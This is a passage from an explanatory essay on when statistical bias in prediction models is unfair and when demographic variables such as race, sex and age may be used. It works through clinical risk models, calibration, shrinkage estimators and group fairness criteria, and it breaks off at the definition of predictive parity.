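# Whether bias in statistical models is unfair, and when demographic variables may be used

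## How a prediction model turns group differences into decisions

A statistical prediction model estimates how likely an outcome is for an individual, using data on people whose outcomes are known. Doctors consult such models before prescribing heart drugs or ordering biopsies, banks use them to screen loan applicants, and many US states and localities use them to inform bail and parole decisions. The results often differ between groups. One sex or ethnic group may receive higher predicted risks than another, or receive wrong predictions more often, and critics commonly call such a difference bias. In statistics, bias means a systematic departure from a stated standard, which is not necessarily wrong. Calling a decision or distribution unfair is a moral judgement that it wrongs a person or group.

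Much of the debate concerns whether a systematic difference between groups in a model's results is unfair, and when a model may use a person's group membership, such as race, sex or age, as an input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, scholars who write about fairness often talk past one another because they have not made clear what they take fairness to require. In medicine, much of the recent controversy is about race as an input. Some policymakers, professional organisations and scholars want to remove race from clinical models altogether, while others warn that removing it could widen existing gaps in health. The controversy is unresolved, according to *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024), the product of a 14-member US expert panel.

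### From patient data to a predicted risk

A clinical prediction model computes the risk of a health outcome from a set of patient characteristics, called predictors. Diagnostic models estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate the probability that an event will happen later. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a standard for reporting such models, lists the Gail model for breast cancer and FRAX for hip and other bone fractures among the well-known examples.

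To build a model, researchers collect the records of people whose outcome they know and fit a formula that links the predictors to it. In logistic regression, a traditional method, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the risk, each x is a predictor such as age or blood pressure, and each b is a weight that the researchers estimate from the data. The weights express correlations, so a large weight does not show that the predictor causes the outcome. Machine-learning methods replace the weighted sum with more flexible functions, but the output has the same form, a probability for each patient.

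In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced PREVENT, a set of equations that predict cardiovascular risk, with separate equations for women and men. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) list the inputs of the basic version as age, two cholesterol measurements, systolic blood pressure, a measure of kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and current treatment with blood-pressure drugs or statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). They varied one input at a time to measure its effect on predicted risk. For a 50-year-old woman with otherwise average values, the predicted ten-year risk rises from 1.4% at a systolic pressure of 90 to 8.2% at 200.

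### The decision threshold

Clinicians use a decision threshold to turn a predicted risk into a decision, offering a test or treatment when the risk is at or above the threshold. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton, 2026) summarises the thresholds in the 2026 US cholesterol guideline. Under the guideline, doctors should recommend a cholesterol-lowering drug to adults without known arterial disease when their ten-year PREVENT risk of heart attack or stroke is 5% or more. Between 3% and 5%, such a drug is reasonable after a discussion between doctor and patient. Patients with risks of 4.9% and 5.1% therefore receive different advice although their risks barely differ. Anything that moves an estimate across a threshold, including a group variable, can change what the patient is offered.

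The right risk threshold for treatment depends on how much good or harm the treatment can do. Suppose that treating a person who has the condition brings a benefit B, and treating a person who does not have it does harm H. At risk p, treatment brings an average benefit of pB and an average harm of (1 − p)H, so it is worthwhile when p / (1 − p) exceeds H / B. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for choosing advanced over conservative surgery. Nine in ten women at exactly that risk do not have cancer, so a surgeon who uses this threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. The surgeon therefore implicitly values the benefit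 of a necessary operation at nine times the harm of an unnecessary one.

Clinicians differ in how they weigh the two errors. In discussions about ADNEX, clinicians from different countries arrived at thresholds from 5% (accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (up to three for every two). A woman with a predicted risk of 20% would have the advanced operation under some of these thresholds and the conservative one under others, even though the model is the same.

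### Error rates in two groups

In this invented example, clinicians apply one model to two groups with different rates of disease. "Cases" are people who have the disease, and the model "flags" anyone whose predicted risk reaches the threshold.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases | 200 | 100 |
| Cases flagged (true positives) | 160 | 80 |
| Cases missed (false negatives) | 40 | 20 |
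| Non-cases flagged (false positives) | 160 | 180 |
| Non-cases not flagged (true negatives) | 640 | 720 |
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 31% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has, or will have, the outcome. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, which is 160 of 200 in group A and 80 of 100 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom the model flags, which is 160 of 800 in A and 180 of 900 in B. Medical papers often report its complement, specificity, which is 80% here. The model performs identically in both groups on these measures. But positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is 160 of 320 in A and 80 of 260 in B.

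Since the error rates are equal, the gap in predictive value comes entirely from the base rates. With sensitivity s, false positive rate f and base rate r,

positive predictive value = sr / (sr + f(1 − r)).

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the share of flagged people who have the disease is 0.16 / 0.32, or 50%, in group A and 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%, in group B. The share is lower in B because B has fewer cases to find and more healthy people to flag by mistake. If every flag leads to a biopsy, half of the biopsies in A are unnecessary, compared with 69% in B, but A has twice as many missed cases.

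Recorded base rates can be inaccurate. For example, doctors may overlook a disease more often in one group, so the records understate how common it is there. Even when the recorded difference is accurate, how it arose could matter morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises both points about any gap in base rates between social groups.

### Calibration

Error rates measure mistakes in sorting people as flagged or unflagged. Calibration is how closely the risk estimates, before any sorting, match observed frequencies. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give the standard example in *Calibration*: in a well-calibrated model, among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10 in 100 have or develop the event.

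Suppose the model behind the table produces only two values, 41% for everyone it flags and 4% for everyone else. These values are right for the two groups combined, since 240 of the 580 flagged people are cases, as are 60 of the 1,420 others. But they are wrong within each group. Half of the flagged people in A have the disease, so 41% is too low for them, and 31% of the flagged people in B have it, so 41% is too high. A model calibrated in both groups would have to give members of A and B different risks where this one gives them the same risk, which requires either group membership as an input or other predictors that capture the difference. The correction would change nobody's treatment if the decision threshold were 10%, but if it were 40%, the flagged people in B would no longer be treated.

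Miscalibration can greatly change how many people are selected for treatment. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, that other researchers had tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The two ranked patients by risk about equally well. At a threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011, which was well calibrated, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206. In the United States, the equations that PREVENT replaced overestimated present-day risk by 40% to 80%, according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*.

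A model can be well calibrated in every group and still have different error rates between groups. Ladin and colleagues show this with a simulation of 2 million patients in two groups. They generated the outcomes from a known formula and used the same formula as the model, so every predicted risk was correct by construction. The average risk was 7.1% in one group and 13.0% in the other. At a threshold of 10%, sensitivity was 42% in the lower-risk group and 78% in the higher-risk group, and the false positive rates were 19% and 54%. Both rates were higher in the higher-risk group because a larger share of its patients were above the threshold, including those who did not go on to have the outcome. The difference in sensitivity alone therefore does not show that the model is faulty for the lower-risk group.

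### Age, sex and race as inputs

A demographic variable is a recorded group characteristic that a model uses as an input. Collins and colleagues define a fair model as one that does not discriminate on attributes such as age, race or ethnicity, sex or gender, and socioeconomic status. These attributes are quite different kinds of data.

Age is a number calculated from date of birth, and it means the same thing in every hospital. It also has a large effect on cardiovascular risk. In PREVENT, a woman with otherwise average values has a ten-year risk of 0.3% at age 30 and 17.4% at 79; for a man, the figures are 0.7% and 22.8%. Sex is a category, usually with two values in medical data, and it can reflect both bodily differences and differences in how women and men live. Krishnan and colleagues calculated that the average man reaches a risk of 7.5% at age 63 and the average woman at 68. The 2025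 US blood-pressure guideline uses that risk level in recommending medication, so a patient's sex can affect their treatment.

Race is not based on a comparable measurement. In *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies defined race as a sociopolitical construct that people devised to describe and rank one another, and that varies with time and place. Human genetic variation is continuous and overlaps across racial groups. The committee points out, for example, that the distribution of the sickle cell trait follows that of malaria, although many Americans think of sickle cell disease as a Black disease. Race can still predict illness because it correlates with income, discrimination and other conditions that affect health. In a model, race then serves as a proxy, or stand-in, for those conditions. The developers of PREVENT kept age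 and sex but left out race, in line with the view that racial differences in heart disease have social causes. An expanded version of the equations can include an index of social deprivation.

Demographic categories also depend on who defines them. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, Im, Passel and colleagues (2026) estimate that population at 3.1 million by reported ancestry alone, and at 5.2 million when they also consider birthplace, language and other factors. The US Census Bureau classifies all of them as White. In 2024 the government adopted a separate category for federal statistics, but the Trump administration has twice delayed the change and has proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census.

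Hospitals also introduce errors when they record race. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared the race that parents reported for 4,333 children in Michigan with the race in the children's medical records. The three health systems offered 17, 6 and 49 racial categories. Depending on the system, the record exactly matched the parent's answer for only 41% to 78% of children. Merging the answers into five or six broad groups raised agreement to between 79% and 88%. When a record listed a child as Black, the parent nearly always agreed, but the records listed as Black only 71% to 91% of the children whose parents described them as Black. Freed and colleagues suggest that some staff feel uncomfortable asking about race and enter their own guess. Klinger and colleagues, whose figures appear in *Knowledge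 Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, similarly found that records identified 70.9% of people who call themselves Black and 83.8% of those who call themselves Hispanic.

Errors in recorded race directly affect the predicted risk when a model uses race. If developers built the model with self-reported race but a hospital enters a clerk's guess, some patients receive the estimate for a group they do not belong to. Ladin and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals define and collect race the same way the developers did, and note that self-report is the usual gold standard.

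## What "bias" means, and when it is also unfair

The Michigan hospitals' records of race missed many Black children but rarely listed a child as Black by mistake, so a count of Black patients based on those records would be too low. Statisticians would call this bias even if every clerk had acted in good faith, but many other people would hear "racial bias in hospital records" as an accusation.

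In writing about statistical models, "bias" can mean a constant in a formula, an error that does not average out, a preference for some patterns over others, a fault in data collection, or prejudice against a group. Only prejudice is objectionable by definition.

### A constant in a formula

An artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function to produce an output. Engineers usually add a constant, called the bias, to the sum. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) traces this usage to ADALINE, a single-layer network that Bernard Widrow developed in 1960. Earlier designs used a threshold, which the weighted sum had to reach before the neuron responded. A constant can replace the threshold because a sum reaches 3 exactly when the sum plus −3 reaches zero.

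The constant a in the logistic regression formula is a bias of this kind. Without it, the model would assign a 50% risk to any patient whose predictors were all zero, however rare the disease. A large constant does not mean that a model treats anyone badly.

### An error that does not average out

Statistical bias is a property of an estimator, which is a rule for computing an estimate from a sample. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, give the usual definition. It is the difference between the estimator's expected value and the true value of the quantity:

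bias = E[T] − θ,

where T is the estimate, θ is the true value, and E[T] is the average of T over all the samples that researchers might have drawn.

A single wrong estimate does not make a method biased in this sense. Suppose people in a population are 170 cm tall on average, and a random sample of ten averages 174 cm. The method is still unbiased, because other random samples would come out too short and the errors would cancel. They would not cancel if the researchers recruited people with a sign-up sheet pinned too high for short people to reach. Stinson (2025), who gives the sign-up sheet example in *Fuck the Algorithm*, uses "estimator bias" more loosely, for any gap between a sample's value and the population's, even when the sample is random. By that definition nearly every sample is biased, so the term no longer distinguishes chance error from a flawed method.

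The standard of comparison also varies. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) describes predictions as statistically biased if they deviate systematically from the model's training data. A model could match those data perfectly and still be far from the truth if the data were wrong. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) compares the make-up of US professions with that of the general population. By that standard, both aerospace engineering (7.8% women) and speech and language pathology (97% women) are statistically biased. This does not settle whether either profession treats anyone unjustly.

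### When a biased estimate is better

Statisticians often choose a biased estimator deliberately, because an unbiased one can vary widely from sample to sample. The amount of variation is the variance, and the two sources of error add up:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a clinic knows that the average systolic blood pressure of all its patients is 130. It wants the average for a small group but has measured only nine members. If individual pressures have a standard deviation of 15, the average of nine has a standard error of 15 / √9 = 5. The true group average is 132. The plain average of the nine readings is unbiased, so its mean squared error equals its variance, 5² = 25.

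The clinic could instead "shrink" the estimate by taking the point halfway between the nine-patient average and the overall average of 130. The expected result is 131, one point too low, so the squared bias is 1. Halving the distance also halves the standard error, to 2.5, so the variance falls to 6.25. The mean squared error is 7.25, less than a third of what it was. But if the true group average were 142, the shrunken estimate would be six points too low on average, and shrinking would increase the mean squared error.

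| True group average | Estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | Unbiased | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 132 | Shrunk halfway | 1 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| 142 | Unbiased | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 142 | Shrunk halfway | 36 | 6.25 | 42.25 |

Shrinking halfway reduces the error whenever the true gap is below about 8.7 points. The clinic does not know the true gap, but it can measure more people. With 900 readings instead of nine, the unbiased estimate has a mean squared error of 0.25, and shrinking raises this to 1.06 even when the gap is two points. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) describes the value of such bias as merely instrumental. The bias is worth having only while it removes more error than it adds, and a model with less bias and no more variance would be better.

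Shrinking can also make the estimates for most groups more accurate while making one group's less accurate. Suppose the clinic has ten small groups, nine with a true gap of two points and one with a gap of twelve, and shrinks all ten estimates halfway. The average mean squared error falls from 25 to 10.75, but the error for the group with the twelve-point gap rises from 25 to 42.25. Stinson argues that this happens widely in machine learning, because developers who maximise average accuracy favour whatever works for the majority in the middle of the distribution.

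The grades that British school-leavers received in 2020 were similarly pulled towards a group's record. After the pandemic led to the cancellation of final exams, an algorithm adjusted teachers' grades to bring them into line with earlier years, relying heavily on each school's past results. If a school had never produced an A\*, the top grade, none of its pupils could receive one, however good their own record. Stinson considers this unfair because a grade is meant to reflect individual achievement, and exceptional pupils at weak schools were marked down because of earlier pupils' results. Grades fell on average at state schools in poor neighbourhoods and rose at fee-paying schools.

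### A preference for some patterns over others

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning from examples is impossible without bias. He used "bias" to mean any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than consistency with the examples. This is usually called inductive bias.

Suppose a researcher knows only that the risk of a disease is 2% at age 40, 4% at 50 and 6% at 60. A straight line through these points gives 8% at age 70, but one smooth curve through them gives 2% and another gives 14%. All three fit the data equally well, so the researcher can't predict the risk at 70 without some other reason to choose among them, such as a preference for simple formulas or the knowledge that this disease becomes more common with age.

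Mitchell's argument shows that some inductive bias is necessary, but not that more is better or that any particular choice is good. Waters and Honenberger point out that at least one generalisation that fits the known cases is wrong about every new case. They add that a choice can be biased relative to the data alone but unbiased relative to everything the researcher knows. For example, a doctor with good evidence that risk rises with age is not being arbitrary if she rejects the curve that drops to 2%.

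An inductive bias can put a small group at a disadvantage even when the data are faultless. K-means, a common method, sorts data points into a chosen number of clusters by placing a centre in each and keeping the total distance from points to centres as small as possible. Stinson describes an example by Ghadiri and colleagues with a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off. With two clusters, k-means minimises the total distance by placing both centres inside the large group, which leaves the small group far from either. When Ghadiri and colleagues changed the quantity that the method minimises, each group got its own centre.

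### Faults in collecting data

Sampling bias arises when some members of a population are more likely than others to enter the data. Street Bump, a smartphone app, detected and reported bumps during car journeys to help a city decide which roads to repair. Smartphones were more common in rich neighbourhoods, so the reports came disproportionately from there. Collecting more reports in the same way would not have helped, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the error caused by who gets sampled.

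A dataset can be complete and still have this fault. A file of everyone convicted of a crime, for example, is not a random sample of those who commit crimes, because the police decide whom to stop and search.

Measurement bias is systematic error in an instrument or procedure. Manufacturers calibrated some blood-oxygen monitors for light skin, and Stinson reports that these devices are less accurate on dark skin, where they often fail to detect clinically important oxygen levels. Adding dark-skinned patients to a study would not correct this error if researchers measured them with the same device. Systematic errors can also affect the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

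### Prejudice

A formula can pass on the effects of prejudice, though it cannot itself be prejudiced, because prejudice is an attitude. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university that uses past records to predict which students will succeed. If racism at the university has held back minority students, the records will show that they succeed less often. A standard model will then predict lower chances for new minority students, even if the people who built it are not prejudiced.

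Disputes about bias often confuse where a problem enters a system with who is to blame for it. In 2020, a tool for sharpening blurry photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that training the same system on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson objects that design choices can also cause bias, as k-means shows. Even if the bias comes from the data, the people who collected them may or may not have acted responsibly.

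### Does bias have to be unfair?

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), acknowledged that statisticians use the word "bias" neutrally, but they focused on bias that matters morally. They call a computer system biased if it discriminates against some people systematically and unfairly, whether or not its designers intended it to. It discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A single random malfunction that denies someone a loan is therefore not bias, because it is not systematic. Refusing loans to people who never repay them is not bias either, if that is a reasonable ground. This definition matches what most people mean when they complain of bias, but it makes "biased but fair" a contradiction, and we would need another word for the shrunken estimate.

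Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard, whether statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. The same model can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another, and sometimes its developers have to choose which standard to meet. They might train a model for allocating healthcare on data that reflect a more just distribution than the existing one, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. Or the law might forbid them to use a variable that improves predictions. Leaving it out would make the predictions depart from the facts, as they did in the previous section's model that gave flagged people in both groups the same risk.

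One objection is that this definition covers too much. Waters and Honenberger note that any crime deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour, and an athlete who fails a trial deviates from the standard for the team, but nobody would call either biased. Fazelpour and Danks require the deviation to be systematic, which excludes one-off lapses but not the systematic lawbreaking of a career burglar.

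The philosopher Thomas Kelly proposed in 2022 that typical cases of bias involve breaking a symmetry. A coin is biased if heads and tails are not equally likely, and a referee is biased if he penalizes one team but not the other for the same foul. A burglar breaks a rule but is not biased, because the law against burglary does not require anyone to treat two things alike. Waters and Honenberger apply the idea to AI and define bias as violating a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. Statistical bias fits this definition quite well, since it consists of errors that do not balance out.

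Much then depends on which symmetry is relevant, which the definition leaves open. If a clinic offers treatment to everyone above the same predicted risk, it treats equal risks equally but will usually treat a larger share of one group than of another. To treat equal shares of both groups, it will usually need a different threshold for each, so two people with the same predicted risk may be treated differently.

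Waters and Honenberger therefore treat whether a bias is acceptable as a separate question. They say a bias might be unacceptable because it makes a model less accurate, distributes something unfairly, or departs from a sound way of reasoning or deciding. For example, a charity might promise to rank requests for food by urgency, while its staff send every request from certain places to the bottom of the list. This breaks the charity's own procedure and is probably also unfair to the people who live there. These reasons don't automatically make a bias unacceptable. An unfair system could be acceptable if even the worst-off people benefit from it and no fairer one is feasible.

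Waters and Honenberger discuss a model for prostate cancer that has a higher false positive rate for men than for women, and a model of reoffending that has a higher rate for Black Americans than for white Americans. They accept the first gap but reject the second, although both have the same statistical form. Women do not have prostates, so men are not getting a less accurate test than women who also need it. But Black and white defendants have the same interest in not being wrongly classed as dangerous, and the history of racial injustice in the United States makes the gap between them more serious.

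### "Biased models are fair models"

In a paper subtitled "Biased models are fair models", Lindloff and Siegert imagine a model trained on data about every child in the world and used to design a school curriculum. The data has no sampling bias, but a single curriculum would not suit both a physically disabled boy in suburban Africa and a girl in a European city who has selective mutism. They conclude that a model can be unbiased but still unfair, and that fairness sometimes requires treating people differently. They call this "good" bias, and distinguish it from "bad" bias, or discrimination, which is treating people differently based on characteristics that are irrelevant to the outcome, such as race or gender in hiring.

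They are right that equal treatment can be unfair, but their subtitle overstates the point. They themselves hold that a hiring model that marks women down is both biased and unfair, so at most some biased models are fair. Their curriculum example is also less clear than it looks, because complete data do not guarantee unbiased predictions for each group. If the model predicts average progress for every child, its errors cancel out across all children, but it may be consistently wrong about disabled children. If it predicted each child's progress accurately, the unfairness would come from the decision to teach every child the same way.

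A deeper problem with the criterion of relevance is that it can count unfair treatment as fair. Lindloff and Siegert explain relevance with a program that tells apples from cucumbers, for which shape and colour are relevant because they help it tell the two apart. In this sense a characteristic is relevant if it predicts the outcome, and race sometimes does. In the university that Fazelpour and Danks imagine, race predicts success because racism holds some students back. Under a purely predictive test, it would therefore be fair to turn those students away.

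Lindloff and Siegert could reply that race is morally irrelevant to admission even where it is predictive. That is plausible, but someone would then have to decide which characteristics ought to count before using the criterion to identify discrimination, and the criterion was supposed to settle that question.

Danks and London describe a harder case. Suppose a trait affects how well people do a job, and an employer may fairly consider it, but it is difficult to measure. Gender is correlated with the trait. May the employer use gender as a proxy for it? Gender itself should not affect how an employer judges someone's work, but the employer cares only about the trait. Danks and London leave the question open. Predictive relevance does not answer it, because the example already assumes that gender is predictive. Race raises a similar question in clinical models where it stands in for deprivation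 or discrimination.

### The case against a neutral word

Edenberg and Wood argue that the neutral use of "bias" can be harmful. Computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists use the word differently, often without saying so. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed papers on bias in language technology in 2020 and found that most did not engage critically with what bias is. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, such as explicit use of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a practice disproportionately affects a protected group without a business justification. A hiring model that takes sex as an input could be statistically unbiased and still count as disparate treatment in law.

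Edenberg and Wood accept that it helps to separate these meanings. But they worry that if "bias" comes to mean any deviation from any standard, no model could be free of it, and a company could dismiss demands for unbiased algorithms as impossible to meet. When people complain of algorithmic bias, they usually mean racism, sexism or some other longstanding injustice, and that complaint is no weaker because statisticians also use the word for something harmless.

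This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it does not show that the neutral meaning is mistaken. Removing all statistical bias from the clinic's estimates would make most of them worse. Edenberg and Wood themselves say that statistical bias can be morally neutral and that statistically unbiased predictions can be morally wrong. Danks and London consider it uninformative to call an algorithm biased without saying which standard it departs from and whether the departure is objectionable. Describing the error and the wrong separately addresses both concerns. For example, a critic of the blood-oxygen monitors can say that they miss low oxygen more often in patients with dark skin, and that it is unjust to leave those patients with the extra risk.

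Some scholars would rather drop the word "bias" and talk about justice directly. Edenberg and Wood sympathize, but they expect the same disputes to return as disagreements about what justice requires. They follow the philosopher John Rawls in holding that such disagreement has limits, since a theory of justice that cannot explain why racial discrimination is wrong needs revision.

### From bias to unfairness and harm

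Bias and unfairness can occur separately. Suppose the clinic uses its shrunken estimates to divide nurses' time among ten small groups, and every group's true average is within two points of the overall average. The estimate for any group whose true average differs from the overall average is biased. But shrinkage reduces each estimate's mean squared error from 25 to at most 7.25, so every group can expect the clinic to judge its needs more accurately. The model is biased but fair, since it is hard to see which group could reasonably complain.

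Now suppose that, among applicants to the imagined university with the same school results, 80% of white students and 60% of Black students go on to graduate, and racism at the university causes the whole difference. A model that predicts 80% and 60% is statistically unbiased. If the university admits only applicants with a predicted chance of at least 70%, it rejects Black applicants because of obstacles it created. This use of the model is unfair, and more data would only make the 60% estimate more precise. If the university used the same predictions to offer extra mentoring, that objection would not apply, although people who think race should never affect what a university offers would still object.

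Judging whether a bias is unfair requires knowing how it affects people and having a moral view about what they are owed or which grounds for treating them differently are acceptable. Stinson shows this with alphabetical order. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. School boards in the Toronto area sorted pupils alphabetically into online classes in 2020, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils with names beginning with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for classes to start. Stinson also once supervised a university exam in a room for about 80 students whose names began with Z, all but one of them Asian. The sorting was at least as lopsided, but the room had the same desks, lighting and paper as the others, so the students lost nothing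 and had no grounds for complaint.

Harming people is different again, and means leaving them worse off in some way. Edenberg and Wood use a distinction between allocative and representational harm from Kate Crawford, who researches the social effects of AI. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or opportunity because of group identity, as when a woman gets a lower credit limit than her husband although they share their finances. Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces a group's low standing, for example by calling men "athletes" and women "female athletes". Fairness measures in machine learning mostly address allocative harm, which is easier to count.

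People can be harmed without being treated unfairly. If a hospital has too little of a drug and holds a fair lottery for it, the losers are worse off than the winners, but the hospital has not wronged them. Whether people can be treated unfairly without being harmed is more controversial. Stinson thinks that a film service wrongs its users if it recommends films based on a stereotype, even if they enjoy the films.

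Something can be unfair without anyone being to blame. Stinson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have noticed. The school boards in Toronto did not intend to delay Chinese-Canadian pupils, and it is hard to say whether they should have foreseen the delay.

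## How machine learning surveys define bias and fairness

Some surveys of machine learning research define bias and unfairness in terms of each other. Their definitions therefore cannot account for the clinic's shrunken averages, which were biased but fair, or for the imagined university's unfair use of an unbiased prediction. The surveys also collect formal fairness criteria, which are conditions on a model's inputs or results, often written as equations. Several of these criteria cannot be met at the same time when groups have different base rates.

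### Bias as a source of unfairness

Surveys published in 2026 still cite *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019). That paper defines fairness in decision-making as the absence of prejudice or favouritism towards a person or group because of their inherent or acquired characteristics. "Prejudice" and "favouritism" must already mean unjustified preference here. Otherwise, the definition would make it unfair to prefer a trained surgeon to an untrained one, since training is an acquired characteristic.

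Mehrabi and colleagues give no comparable definition of bias, but list 23 types. Some are faults in data, such as sampling bias. Others are errors of reasoning, such as mistaking correlation for causation, or failings of researchers, such as reporting the results that a funder wants. The list also includes Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole population differs from the pattern within its parts. For example, graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall. Individual departments admitted women at equal or slightly higher rates, but women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes.

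Mehrabi and colleagues describe bias in their survey as a possible cause of unfairness, and they allow that some biases may not be unfair to anyone. They mention an image search for chief executives that showed few women, at a time when women led only 5% of the largest US companies. The results matched the facts, but Mehrabi and colleagues do not say whether a search engine should reproduce such facts.

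Later reviews define the two words differently. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), a study of software that recognises facial expressions, uses "bias" for imbalances in a dataset and "fairness" for how even a model's predictions are across groups. Under these definitions, a biased dataset could produce a fair model. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) describes bias in AI as unfair favouring of, or discrimination against, particular groups, and says that fairness metrics detect and measure it. Its description of bias and its claim about metrics are consistent only if every gap a metric measures is unfair, which no calculation can show.

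*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls fairness "theoretically distinct" from bias, but then describes it partly as minimising bias. The paper reviews 45 widely cited articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. None of them reported a fairness metric, although one software toolkit, AI Fairness 360, offers more than 70.

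### Bias as the violation of a metric

Some authors treat bias and unfairness as the same thing. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) calls fairness the opposite of bias and derives its definitions of fairness from two types of bias. A model has Type I bias if it performs unevenly across groups, and Type II bias if its predictions depend on group membership. The invented model from the first section classifies 80% of people correctly in both groups, so if accuracy is the measure of performance, it has no Type I bias and is fair by the first definition. But it flags 32% of group A and 26% of group B, so it has Type II bias and is unfair by the second.

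*Biased Heritage* (2025) instead starts from definitions of fairness and uses "bias metrics" to measure how far a model departs from them. It adds that small departures may be acceptable.

*Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) defines "model bias" as a distance between the predictions for two groups. One version, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is the smallest average change in one group's predicted risks that would give both groups the same distribution. The invented model assigns a risk of 41% to everyone it flags and 4% to everyone else. Raising the predicted risk of 6% of group B from 4% to 41% would make the two distributions identical, so the distance is about 2.2 percentage points.

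Those predictions were miscalibrated within each group. Suppose the developers correct them:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected risk for flagged people | 50% | 31% |
| Corrected risk for everyone else | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Average predicted risk | 20% | 10% |

The distance is now 10 points, because the average prediction in each group equals that group's base rate. Removing the statistical bias in each group has made the "model bias" more than four times as large.

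If "biased" means "fails this fairness metric", and failing the metric counts as unfairness, then a biased model is unfair by definition, and calling it unfair adds nothing to the measurement. A critic would need a separate argument that the metric captures what people are owed to show that the model wrongs anyone. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write "unfairness (bias)" as if the words were interchangeable, so the reader has to work out which sense they intend.

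The choice of metric can also change whether a model counts as biased. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that experts in educational testing call a well-calibrated test free from predictive bias. The corrected model is unbiased by that standard, but more biased than before by the distance measure. Lindloff and Siegert are therefore right to reject the idea that bias and fairness are two ends of one scale.

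### Criteria that compare groups

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a person has or will have the outcome, and Ŷ = 1 means the model flags them. G is the person's group, R is their predicted risk, and P(… | …) is the probability of the first thing given the second.

**Demographic parity**, or statistical parity, requires the model to flag equal shares of both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

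The invented model fails this criterion because it flags 32% of group A and 26% of group B. Checking the criterion does not require knowing anyone's true outcome. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say that this makes it practical where reliable outcome data are lacking, and that many legal and professional frameworks use it. But a clinic could satisfy it by using the model to flag 32% of group A and flagging a random 32% of group B.

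A conditional version compares only people who are alike in certain legitimate respects, and someone has to decide which respects those are. For example, an analyst might compare the pay of men and women who work the same hours.

**Equalized odds** requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

The invented model meets this condition, with rates of 80% and 20% in both groups. It also meets **equal opportunity**, which is the same condition for y = 1 only. When a flag brings a benefit, such as a loan to someone who would repay it, equal opportunity gives deserving people in both groups the same chance of getting it. When a flag brings a burden, such as detention, equal opportunity still allows one group to be flagged by mistake more often than the other.

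**Predictive parity** requires equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

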